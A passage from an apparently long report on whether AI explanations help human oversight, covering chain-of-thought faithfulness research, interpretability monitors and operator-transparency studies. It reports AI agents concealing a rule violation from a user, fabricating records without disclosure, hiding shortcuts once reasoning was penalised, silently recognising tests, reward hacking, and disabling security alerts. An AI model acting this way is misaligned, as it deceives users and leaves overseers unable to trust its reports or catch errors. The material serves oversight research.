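An agent's message to its user can also contradict its reasoning. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?*, a forum post, describes how an agent from an official Google tutorial behaved when one of its tools returned an unexpected response. In its chain of thought, the model identified the relevant rule and recognized that it could comply by refusing the request. It broke the rule anyway and concealed the violation in its message to the user. This is only one case, but it shows why engineers can't assume that the message summarizes the reasoning.

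When asked to explain a decision, a model may also describe how a person would have made it instead of how the model did. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One pathway in the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. The model had learned to add and to explain addition from different evidence, so its explanation didn't have to match its method. An engineer who asks an agent "why these accounts?" may likewise get the reason that a sensible database administrator would give.

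Of the four, the log shows most reliably what the agent did. OpenAI's safety researchers use AI auditors to provoke bad behaviour in test environments. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that these audits have found agents that made up replacement records without telling the user. A complete log would contain the command that wrote those records. A complete log of the database agent's actions would show that it had opened the old file before it proposed the deletion, but not whether the comment had affected its choice.

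### Planting a cause and looking for it

To measure faithfulness, researchers need to know the real cause of a decision, and the usual way to know it is to supply one:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep the cases where the model switches to C.
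4. Check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

The score is then

faithfulness = (switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint) / (all answers that switched to the hint)

If 200 of 1,000 answers switch to the one the hint suggests, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 50 of those 200, the score is 50 / 200 = 25%. Some answers change between runs even without the hint, so a careful study also estimates how many of the 200 would have switched by chance.

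The test works because only the hint changes. However, it detects only the omission of that one planted cause, and a model that mentions the hint may still leave out other influences. The questions also usually come from exams and require a single answer, whereas an agent takes dozens of steps.

A second kind of test changes the reasoning instead of the question. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how researchers working with Anthropic's Claude models cut the chain of thought short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If inserting a serious mistake in the middle of the reasoning doesn't change the final answer, the answer probably didn't depend on that part.

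The engineer's company could adapt the first test to its own agent. It would run the agent on a copy of the database, 20 times with the comment in the old file and 20 times with it removed. If the agent proposes the same accounts every time, the comment made little difference. If the choice changes, the company can count how many explanations from the runs with the comment mention it.

### Results from 2023 to 2026

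Miles Turpin and colleagues published the best-known early result in 2023. They steered GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 towards wrong answers, for instance by arranging the worked examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always A. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of 13 reasoning tasks. The models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the pattern that had led to them.

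Those models predate reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. Many people hoped these would be more open about their reasons, and *Lie to Me* cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary models. That comparison used only one type of hint, in which the user appears to favour an answer.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested six types of hint in 2025, including information the model had supposedly obtained without authorisation. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so an engineer can't take a long, careful explanation as a sign that it is complete.

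Models may also mention harmful hints more often than helpful ones. *Lie to Me* describes research by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. This is worrying for anyone who supervises an agent over a long period. The comment about test accounts was a helpful hint for years, and the agent could have relied on it all that time without mentioning it. The engineer would then have had no reason to warn the agent when the numbering changed.

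#### Two very different numbers for one model

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) tests for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints in the prompts. It asks models pairs of questions such as "Is X longer than Y?" and "Is Y longer than X?". A model that answers yes to both, with a plausible argument each time, can't have derived both answers from the facts. The rate of such rationalisation was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 7% for Claude Haiku 3.5. It was much lower for stronger models: 2.17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1, and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning enabled.

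Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not mention the hint in three quarters of cases in one experiment, but it almost never rationalised in the other, which used paired questions. Much of the difference comes from which decisions each experiment counts. The hint tests count only decisions that the hint is known to have influenced, whereas the paired questions cover a range of ordinary decisions, most of which have no such unusual cause.

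Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions, something irrelevant or outdated drives 100 of them, and the agent's reasoning mentions the real cause in 25 of those 100. Only 75 of the 10,000 explanations, or 0.75%, leave out the cause, so the operator will rightly come to regard the explanations as dependable. But those 75 are among the decisions the operator most needs to veto.

#### Predicting hint use before the model writes

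*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) compares a language model's written reasoning with its internal state. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations, and a probe is a small classifier trained to detect one particular thing in them. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to predict whether a model would use a planted hint. Probes run before the model wrote any reasoning did as well as a second language model that read the entire chain of thought, and probes run after the reasoning did better than that second model.

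A careful reader of the chain of thought could learn no more about a hint's influence than researchers could already detect with a probe before the reasoning began. The text can still be useful, because a probe has to be trained for a specific cause, and nobody would have trained one for comments about account numbers. But the result suggests that what influences the model's decision is often already determined before the model writes the reasoning that an operator reads.

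### How training changes what the reasoning reveals

Developers can accidentally make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly also applied to the model's chain of thought. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, so anyone who judged the run by reading the reasoning would have seen a large improvement. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

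Training adjusts a model in whatever way reduces the penalty. When the penalty depends on what the model writes in its reasoning, the model can avoid it by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less, and the second may be easier to learn. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. In its safety report, quoted at length in thezvi's blog post *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google also rules out using the output of its reasoning monitors as a training signal.

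Anthropic has made the same mistake as Google. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a forum post, criticises the company for several similar incidents. It warns that innocent-looking reasoning may lead investigators to conclude wrongly that a model's bad behaviour was unintentional. If a company uses such a model's reasoning to start training the next one, the next model may also learn to produce reasoning that looks innocent.

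Training can also push the other way. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, in *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, first trained a model to state when a cue in the prompt had influenced it. They then put it through reinforcement learning in an environment that rewarded wrong answers if a cue pointed to them, so the model had every incentive to exploit the cues. The results were as follows:

| Preparation before reinforcement learning | Responses that exploited a cue without mentioning it |
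|---|---|
| Training to mention cues | 6% |
| None | 88% |
| Training to resist cues | 99% |

The prepared model mentioned a cue's influence in 8% of cases before the first stage, 42% after it and 94% after the second. The second stage used cues that the model had not seen in the first, so the model had learned something more general than a list of phrases. But these were still cues in a prompt that pointed to a wrong answer, and an outdated comment in one of several hundred files is harder to single out. The prepared model also still exploited the cues, although it was easier to supervise.

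An update can change an agent's explanations while its work stays the same, as with Drone 3 after a retraining. The engineer's company should therefore repeat its 40 test runs after every update.

### Turning internal activity into text

If the written reasoning can leave out a cause, an alternative is to look for it in the model's activations. Several tools now translate some of what the activations contain into words.

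The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is one of the simpler methods for reading a model's activations. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. Researchers average many of these tables to estimate how the activations in a middle layer of the network affect the words the model is likely to produce. This gives them a fixed formula for each layer that turns its activations into a list of related words. When the database agent writes its delete command, the list might include "test" and "dummy". Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved version that groups similar activations and discards the groups that give poor readings. This version finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, though they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

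*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar projection to test the reasoning itself. For each piece of text in the chain of thought, the method traces which concepts appear inside the model, how they pass from layer to layer, and whether they show up in what the model writes. A classifier trained on these traces flags unfaithful reasoning and indicates where it starts to diverge.

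Natural language autoencoders produce full sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build them from two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbaliser V, turns an activation h into a written description. The second, the reconstructor R, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training the two together makes

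R(V(h)) ≈ h

as nearly true as possible. The description has to carry real information about the activation, because otherwise the reconstructor would have nothing to work from.

Anthropic used this method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model had internally represented the situation as a test without mentioning this in its written reasoning, and other methods supported these findings. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. The reconstructor may ignore some details in a description, and the training does not penalize a false detail that the reconstructor ignores.

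Even an accurate description shows only what information is present in the model. The idea that the accounts are test data might be active just because the agent has read the comment, while something else determines its choice. The engineer can find out whether the comment mattered by removing it and running the agent again from the same point. This would take a few minutes, which is far too slow for Drone 3's operator but acceptable when an agent is already waiting for approval.

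The tools also differ in speed. A probe or a lens needs only a small calculation on numbers the model has already produced. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presents probes that detect in real time when a model is exploiting a loophole in its task. An autoencoder writes its description with a network as large as the original, so running it on every word of a long task would take a lot of computation. A practical design could run probes continuously and run the autoencoder only when a probe raises an alert.

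Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production. Translating internal activity into text is proving workable, Lindsey writes, but a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been difficult to achieve. Lindsey does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They also require access to the model's activations, which companies that rent a model over the internet normally don't have, so the engineer depends on the developer to run the tool and pass on the result.

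### Why incomplete reasoning is still worth reading

Most of the hint experiments use hints that take no thought to follow, such as "the professor thinks it's C", so the model has no need to write anything about them. This makes written reasoning look worse than it may be in practice. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested hints that were harder to use, for example because the model had to do a calculation to extract the answer. According to *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, the models often followed the simple hints without mentioning them. They followed the complex hints only slightly more often than chance, and when they did, they worked through them in the chain of thought.

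A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it has to produce the next piece of text, so for a longer calculation it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. On such tasks the chain of thought is part of the computation, and a step that is necessary for the result is likely to appear in it. Emmons and colleagues tested only Google's Gemini models. The forum post repeats the experiment on other families of models and, as its title indicates, reaches the same conclusion.

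The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that models are also much worse at following instructions about how to shape their reasoning than about how to shape their final answers. This is another reason to prefer the chain of thought to a polished message.

The database agent must go through a long sequence of work to find 12,000 accounts, check what depends on them and choose the order of deletion, and most of this work will probably appear in the text. Trusting the comment takes a single step, so it can easily go unmentioned. The engineer can therefore rely on the reasoning more when it reveals a problem than when it doesn't. The sentence "numbers starting with 9 are test data" would show the engineer the mistake, but the deletion may still be wrong even if the reasoning contains nothing suspicious.

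This argument may weaken as models improve, because stronger models can do more without writing anything down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A newer model may therefore not need to write down its steps on a task where its predecessor did. The text is still valuable for now. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, as quoted by thezvi, calls monitoring the chain of thought one of the company's most effective techniques.

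### What agent products show before an action

Users of agent products usually get explanations through an approval prompt, which appears before an action and waits for a yes or no. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025, to ask permission before steps with real consequences, such as making a purchase. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have settings that make them ask before editing files or running commands that could change something.

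These prompts mostly show what the agent will do. For an edit, Claude Code displays the lines it would add and remove. For a command, it displays the exact text and the model's short description of what the command does. Codex can add a one-sentence justification for running a command outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it normally works.

The command in such a prompt deserves more trust than the description and justification. It comes straight from the software that will run it, so it is accurate whatever the model's reasons were. The model wrote the other two parts, and either could be wrong. But the command is also the hardest part to understand. A one-line command may delete every account whose number starts with 9 without showing that 12,000 accounts match or that some belong to paying customers.

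Conventional software can fill this gap by running a harmless query first and adding the result to the prompt:

> The agent proposes to delete 12,000 accounts whose numbers start with 9. The reason it gives is that they have had no logins for six months. According to the database, 3,100 of these accounts paid an invoice this year. The last backup was at 02:00 today.

The agent's reason in this prompt is the same unfaithful one as before. The engineer can still see that something is wrong, because the number of paid invoices comes from the database, not from what the model wrote. The designer has to anticipate which facts will matter for each type of action, much as Drone 3's designer has to anticipate the operator's most likely question.

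A stated reason still helps with mistakes that no query would find. OpenAI describes an agent that was told by its user not to send messages on Slack, the workplace chat service. The agent took this to include notifications from a monitoring system and disabled the security alerts. If it had shown the user a prompt reading "turning off security alerts, because you asked for no Slack messages", the user would have had an accurate reason for the bad decision and an easy chance to correct it.

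To avoid constant interruptions, these products also let people approve a whole class of commands in advance or turn the prompts off. An engineer who chose "don't ask again" for database commands on Monday, when the agent was only reading tables, might therefore see no prompt before the agent deletes the accounts on Thursday.

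## Do explanations during operation help operators?

In most experiments, people judge an agent's proposals better when they can see its reasons and predictions. They often understand more of what the agent is doing, too. Reading the explanations takes time, but people usually don't find the work harder. However, explanations can lead people to accept bad advice. Much of the evidence comes from students using simulators, and researchers have only begun to test people who supervise language-model agents.

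### Three levels of transparency

Many of the experiments use the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes its three levels, which correspond to perceiving, comprehending and projecting in Endsley's account.

| SAT level | What the agent shows | What Drone 3's screen might show |
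|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals and plans | "Diverting to site B" |
| 2 | Its reasons and the constraints it considered | "Charge too low for site A, where the minimum is 10%" |
| 3 | Predicted results, the chance of success and any uncertainty | "Predicted charge 3% at A, 14% at B, give or take 2 points" |

The levels are independent, so Drone 3 could show its predictions without its reasons. However, experiments usually add one level on top of another. They can show whether predictions help people who already have the reasons, but not whether predictions alone would work as well. Knowing this would help a designer with room for 24 words decide what to display.

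The 2018 version of the model also lets the person inform the agent. For example, if a colleague with a spare battery is waiting at site A, the 10% minimum matters less than usual. The operator could tell the drone to relax the minimum, but only if the screen has shown that the drone is applying it.

### Measuring situation awareness

The best-known test of situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Researchers stop a simulation at moments participants can't predict, blank the screens and ask questions, such as how much charge Drone 3 has, why it is diverting and where it will be in a minute. They then compare the answers with the simulator's records. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is easier to run, but it asks people to rate their own awareness, so an operator who has misread the screen can still give a high rating.

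SAGAT and SART, two measures of situation awareness, can give different results. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed an experiment in which transparency improved awareness as measured by SAGAT but not by SART. They suggest that SART may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself.

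Selkowitz and colleagues used questions like SAGAT's to test the SAT model. Participants watched for threats while monitoring a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. When the display showed the robot's predictions as well as its actions and reasons, participants understood its reasons better and forecast its actions more accurately. The effect was modest, with the choice of display accounting for about 6% of the variation in comprehension scores. Displaying the robot's uncertainty as well brought no further gain.

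Predictions helped people understand reasons, which makes sense for Drone 3 too. "Charge too low" is easier to understand when the operator can see that the drone is predicted to arrive with 3% charge.

### Better decisions about proposals

Mercado and colleagues tested whether such information also improves decisions, in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). College students directed several kinds of unmanned vehicle, and an agent recommended a main plan and a second choice for each mission. The agent was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. Someone who always followed it would have been right 62.5% of the time.

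The students decided best when the screen showed all three SAT levels. They were more likely to follow the agent when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different screen and tested uncertainty as a separate addition. Participants again decided best with the most information, which this time included the uncertainty.

These conditions favour explanation. The agent was wrong because it lacked outside information, so seeing its reasons could help people notice what it had missed. The agent was also simulated, so the researchers could decide what it would explain. The experiments show what accurate reasons can do for an operator, but they don't test unfaithful ones, such as Drone 3's message about the wind.

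The wider evidence is less consistent. Australia's DST Group found only five studies that compared levels of transparency. With a broader search, van de Merwe and colleagues found 17 experiments published up to January 2021. Nine measured situation awareness, and some of these found that transparency improved it while others found no effect. Transparency looked most promising where people responded to proposals or supervised an agent, as Drone 3's operator does, and less promising where they only watched.

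The content of the message also mattered. In one of the 17 experiments, a robot reported what it detected and did, for instance that it was turning left because of an obstacle on the right. Adding that the turn was meant to avoid a collision didn't improve awareness. Most people could probably work that out, just as Drone 3's operator doesn't need to be told that the drone is trying to land safely.

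A later meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, as described in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), found that transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed. Transparency also made people depend more on automation, which is an improvement only where they previously relied on it too little.

### Workload and response time

Most experiments have not found that explanations increase operators' mental workload; only two in the 2022 review did. In one, participants' eyes rested on the display for longer. In the other, the increase came mainly from a questionnaire item on physical effort, which participants may have used to report the extra reading. Some displays reduced workload, including one that showed an unmanned aircraft's flight path and what the aircraft could still do by itself.

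Response time is a more serious concern for an operator with 20 seconds. Mercado and colleagues found no delay from extra information, but Stowers and colleagues found that it made responses significantly slower. Screen layout may explain the difference, because Mercado's team put much of the information on the map, while Stowers's team moved it to a separate area below. Neither experiment tested this explanation, but it is a good reason for Drone 3's designer to put the predicted charges beside the two landing sites.

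The clearest evidence from professionals comes from *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues. They asked 34 navigators to interpret a system that steers ships away from collisions, using 16 traffic situations and four levels of transparency. More transparency improved situation awareness without adding workload, and it cancelled out the effect of heavy traffic on comprehension. But when the display included the system's reasoning, the navigators took longer to understand what it had decided and planned to do.

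The team developed the interface carefully. According to van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, they observed and interviewed 11 navigators and held design workshops with five as part of the research. Better design might shorten the delay further but seems unlikely to remove it. The researchers advise caution in time-critical applications.

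A slower response can be worthwhile if the decision improves and the operator still meets the deadline. Average response times don't show how often operators miss it. If operators take 12 seconds on average with an explanation and 9 without, both averages are within Drone 3's 20-second window, but a few responses may still take longer than that. With a timed veto, the system treats each of those late responses as an acceptance.

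### Trust can rise while performance falls

Trust increased with transparency in both Mercado's and Selkowitz's experiments. Higher trust is useful only when the agent is trustworthy, though it is often presented as a benefit regardless.

Wright and colleagues had people guide a convoy of robotic vehicles while doing several other tasks. An agent called RoboLeader sometimes recommended a new route. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third saw the reason and the age of the report, such as one hour.

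When people had little other information about the routes, giving the reason for a recommendation improved their choices and made them less likely to accept recommendations uncritically. Adding the age of the report removed this benefit. Participants who saw the reason alone performed best but reported less trust in the agent than either of the other two groups, so a supplier that chose a design by surveying them about trust would have picked one of the two worse ones.

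The convoy's operators had to work out what a report's age implied, for example that fog reported an hour earlier might have cleared, while doing other things. In a second experiment, where participants had information about both routes, the reasons no longer helped overall. Results depended more on how prone participants were to complacency.

Trust also predicts behaviour poorly. Pharmer and colleagues found fairly low correlations between how much people said they trusted a decision aid and how often they followed it. They cite a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens that found no significant correlation between the two across individuals.

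*Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, which covers two studies, reports that transparency improved performance and trust overall, but that showing an agent's uncertainty may reduce trust and make the agent seem harder to use. Lower trust could help the operator if the agent is often uncertain.

### The content and timing of messages

Most of the SAT experiments vary how much people see, not when they see it. Driving research has looked at timing more directly.

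In 2015, Jeamin Koo and colleagues tested 64 drivers in a simulated car that sometimes braked by itself. Just before it braked, some drivers heard what the car was doing ("The car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), some heard both and some heard nothing. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing drove poorly, while those who heard only why drove better and liked the messages more. Drivers who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings.

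A bare announcement may therefore be worse than it looks, because it takes attention without helping the person decide what to do. Popularity is also a poor basis for choosing a message, since the safest one was not the most pleasant. These results may not apply to drone 3's operator, who sits at a screen and has 20 seconds, while a driver has much less time and can look at the road.

In 2019, Na Du and colleagues used a driving simulator with 32 people to compare explanations given before and after an automated car acted. They also tested asking the driver to approve the action after hearing the explanation. People trusted the car more and preferred it when the explanation came beforehand, but their anxiety and workload did not differ. This agrees with EASA's advice to inform people before an action that affects the operation. But the experiment measured attitudes, so it doesn't show that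 earlier explanations help people catch mistakes.

An explanation can also come long before the action. Pharmer and colleagues asked 72 psychology students to steer a simulated ship away from a collision. An aid recommended a turn, and the students then had 8 seconds to choose one. The aid was right in 28 of the 32 situations that required a turn. Before starting, the students learned that the aid considered distance from the other ship, efficiency and the rules for avoiding collisions at sea. They followed its advice more and steered more safely than participants in an earlier experiment.

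This result supports teaching operators about an agent in advance, but the comparison is confounded. The earlier aid ignored the collision rules, which people like to follow, so the students may have found the new advice more agreeable rather than more understandable. In a second experiment, showing half the participants the aid's confidence beside each recommendation as it appeared brought no benefit.

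Time pressure may also change which kind of help works best. In 2024, Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues gave people logic puzzles with different kinds of AI assistance, some of which were more useful under time pressure than without it. People who tended to over-rely on AI also used the assistance differently from those who didn't. Solving puzzles is very different from flying, but the experiment suggests that a manufacturer can't assume a message that works for relaxed operators will also work during a flight diversion.

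More information can do harm in such conditions. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* cites earlier research in which too much transparency reduced drivers' performance, because the system needed time to present the information and drivers needed time to absorb it.

### Trials with professionals

Of the 17 experiments in the 2022 review, 12 used participants without relevant expertise, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. Professionals may need less explanation because they know the task, and they may object to things students would miss.

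Skraaning and Jamieson ran three experiments with licensed operators in a nuclear power plant simulator, reported in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019). In two of them, the displays showed what the automation was doing to individual components, such as controllers. Operators responded faster to problems and found the work less complex. Their self-rated awareness improved only when they heard spoken messages about which equipment had failed and why.

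The third experiment is closer to supervising an autonomous agent. Automation started up the whole plant by itself, and separate displays showed its current step, past activities and next actions. The displays had no clear benefit. Operators noticed fewer deviations in the plant and checked its condition less often than without them, probably because they watched the agent instead. Drone 3's operator could similarly miss a change in the battery reading while reading about the planner's reasons.

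Results from air traffic control also show that an explanation can be correct and still unhelpful. Hurter, Degas and colleagues, in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, tested 21 experienced and student controllers. An algorithm proposed solutions to conflicts between aircraft, and the controllers saw each solution in one of three forms: alone, with a heat map of safe and unsafe routes, or as a storyboard with alternatives. They had up to a minute to study it. These are average ratings from 1 to 5 for the harder conflicts:

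| Statement | Solution alone | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solution was easy to understand | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| I understand why the system proposed it | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |

The explanations made the solution seem harder to understand and did not make the reasons for it clearer. The heat map showed the good and bad routes the algorithm had explored, which may interest its developers more than a controller who can already recognize a conflict. These findings are opinions rather than test scores, but they support the researchers' conclusion that explanations are not always necessary.

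Controllers may care more about whether advice resembles what they would have done than about how much it is explained. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues varied resemblance and the amount of explanation in simulations with 34 controllers. The main effects they highlight came from resemblance, which influenced whether controllers accepted the advice and how far they agreed with it. They also describe an earlier experiment in which 16 controllers accepted advice more often and faster when it was, without their knowledge, one of their own past solutions. Familiar advice can therefore save time, but its familiarity might also lead controllers to accept a bad proposal.

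In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) tried contrastive explanations of ship manoeuvres on four experienced officers. Their software compares a proposed manoeuvre with the original route and with one alternative, and shows its biggest advantage over each, such as a greater distance from another ship. It repeatedly simulates the next moments so that the explanation appears before the ship has to turn.

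The officers found the comparisons useful for understanding the system, especially with several ships nearby. One officer paid little attention to them in a simple encounter because the planned path on the map was enough. The officers were less sure that the explanations told them enough to accept or reject a manoeuvre, and said the extra information could slow their reactions. In one encounter with two oncoming ships, three of the four officers rejected the proposal because they wanted to contact the other ships first. The system couldn't contact them, so a clearer explanation would not have removed the objection.

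All the encounters included explanations, and the officers could pause and rewind the video. The trial therefore shows what experienced officers think of the method, but not whether it improves their decisions in real time. Jose and colleagues suggest showing explanations on request or only in complex situations. Drone 3's operator would rarely have time to request one, so deciding in advance which situations need explanations looks more practical.

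### Making bad advice convincing

Explanations can improve an operator's overall accuracy while also leading the operator to accept more wrong proposals, which can be dangerous. Suppose that Drone 3 proposes 100 diversions, 80 of them right and 20 wrong. Without explanations, the operator accepts 85% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. With explanations, these figures rise to 95% and 70%. The operator then makes 82 correct decisions instead of 78, but accepts 14 wrong diversions instead of 10.

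| | Right diversions accepted | Wrong diversions vetoed | Correct decisions | Wrong diversions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 68 | 10 | 78 | 10 |
| With explanations | 76 | 6 | 82 | 14 |

The operator makes four more correct decisions but also accepts four more wrong diversions. If a wrong diversion can damage property while a wrong veto usually wastes only a little time, the explanations have made the operation more dangerous. In other cases, a wrong veto can be the more serious mistake.

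The numbers are invented, but Gagan Bansal and colleagues found this kind of effect in 2021. Participants judged whether product reviews were positive or negative and answered questions from a law-school admission test, with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The help improved their results, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

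In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues compared people working with AI to people alone and AI alone. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone, but did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The losses were mainly in decision tasks, and explanations made no significant difference. The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, so most of the systems were much weaker than today's. When the AI was better than the person, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that stronger AI may make these losses worse.

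For Drone 3, this means an operator shouldn't repeat the planner's calculation and veto whenever the answers differ. If the planner is usually better at predicting battery use, many of those vetoes will be mistakes. The operator adds most by using information the planner lacks, such as knowledge of a faulty sensor.

People can also rely too little on good advice. In the earlier ship experiment that Pharmer and colleagues cite, participants followed an aid 71% of the time, although it was right 87% of the time. They stayed more than twice as far from the other ship when they followed the aid as when they didn't.

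Simulator trials suggest that passive acceptance can affect trained people too. *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of displays with nautical students and licensed navigators. Participants preferred displays that helped them predict what would happen, but their awareness did not improve evenly across its three levels, and they tended to make decisions passively. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but a warning in training may not be enough if the display's design makes them more likely to agree with the system.

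#### Deciding before seeing the advice

One possible remedy is to make people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021 with 199 participants who chose which ingredient to replace in a meal to make it healthier. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. These participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who saw a suggestion with an explanation straight away.

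People gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. These designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't. An operator who dislikes the extra step they require may try to bypass it, particularly near the end of a shift.

Drone 3's operator has no time to choose a landing site before seeing the drone's choice, but a recruiter with an hour could rank a few applicants before seeing the agent's ranking. An engineer whose agent proposes to delete database records could first enter how many records should be affected. An engineer who expected 200 would then easily notice if the agent proposed deleting 12,000.

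### Making checks cheaper

Explanations can reduce over-reliance on an AI system when they make its answer easier to check than to work out from scratch. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in 2023 in five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with an AI system's help. Finding the way out of a hard maze takes a lot of effort, but checking a highlighted route for walls is quick. Explanations reduced over-reliance in hard mazes, but not when the maze was easy or the explanation was hard to check.

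People in these studies seem to have weighed the effort of checking against what they would gain. This may help explain why Bansal and colleagues found no such benefit, because a person checking an explanation that highlights a few words in a review still has to read the review and judge it.

The same comparison applies to Drone 3, again with assumed times. The operator might need 15 seconds to find the battery reading, distance and wind and then predict the charge at site A, which is more time than they have. Comparing a stated charge with the battery gauge might take 3 seconds. A list of SHAP values would give the operator nothing to compare. A short message with a number that appears elsewhere on the screen is more useful, unless both readings come from the same faulty sensor.

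Expert knowledge also makes an agent's decisions easier to check. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, asked controllers to think aloud while they watched two agents direct simulated traffic. The display highlighted the aircraft that each agent treated as relevant to its decision. The controllers noticed that one agent, Hawk, was treating the possibility of a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one as a risk. They considered the difference in speed, only 12 knots, negligible, so they could identify the fault without needing an explanation of Hawk's program.

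The other agent, Falcon, showed complete plans for all the aircraft involved. The controllers appreciated this but found it a lot to interpret. They judged both agents by professional standards as well as safety. An agent that controlled aircraft more than necessary could lose their trust even if it was transparent and safe. These findings are preliminary and come from controllers who were observing the traffic rather than responsible for it, but they suggest that designers should highlight whatever professionals already use to judge each other's decisions.

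### Supervising language-model agents

The same difficulty is greater with language-model agents, because they can write a convincing reason for almost any plan. Gaole He and colleagues published one of the first direct tests in 2025, with 248 participants. An agent planned and carried out six everyday tasks in a simulated environment, including booking flights and paying by credit card. People could take part in the planning, the execution or both.

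The agents worked well when the plan was good and people were involved where necessary during execution. But people also trusted plans that looked plausible and were wrong. A step such as "pay the invoice from the main account" looks plausible even if the main account is the wrong one, and operators need information from outside the plan to check.

This fits the maze results, since a fluent plan is easy to read but can be hard to check. It also supports adding facts from the database to an approval prompt, because an engineer can understand those immediately, while checking the agent's own reason might take an afternoon.

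The participants supervised one agent on ordinary tasks and lacked an engineer's knowledge of the system. The experiment was also much shorter than the months an engineer might spend approving prompts, most of them harmless. After five hundred prompts, an engineer may stop reading even the facts that are quick to check.

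## How can one test whether a system's explanations are good enough?

Published experiments suggest which kinds of explanation tend to help, but an electricity company can't learn from them whether Drone 3's messages help its own operators. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most empirical research on oversight consists of controlled studies that use artificial checking tasks and proxy measures. To approve a particular system, someone has to test it with the people who will supervise it.

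The law gives them little to test directly. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to interpret a system's output correctly, but it doesn't define a correct interpretation or state how often an overseer may get it wrong. The manufacturer of Drone 3 has to supply the missing details:

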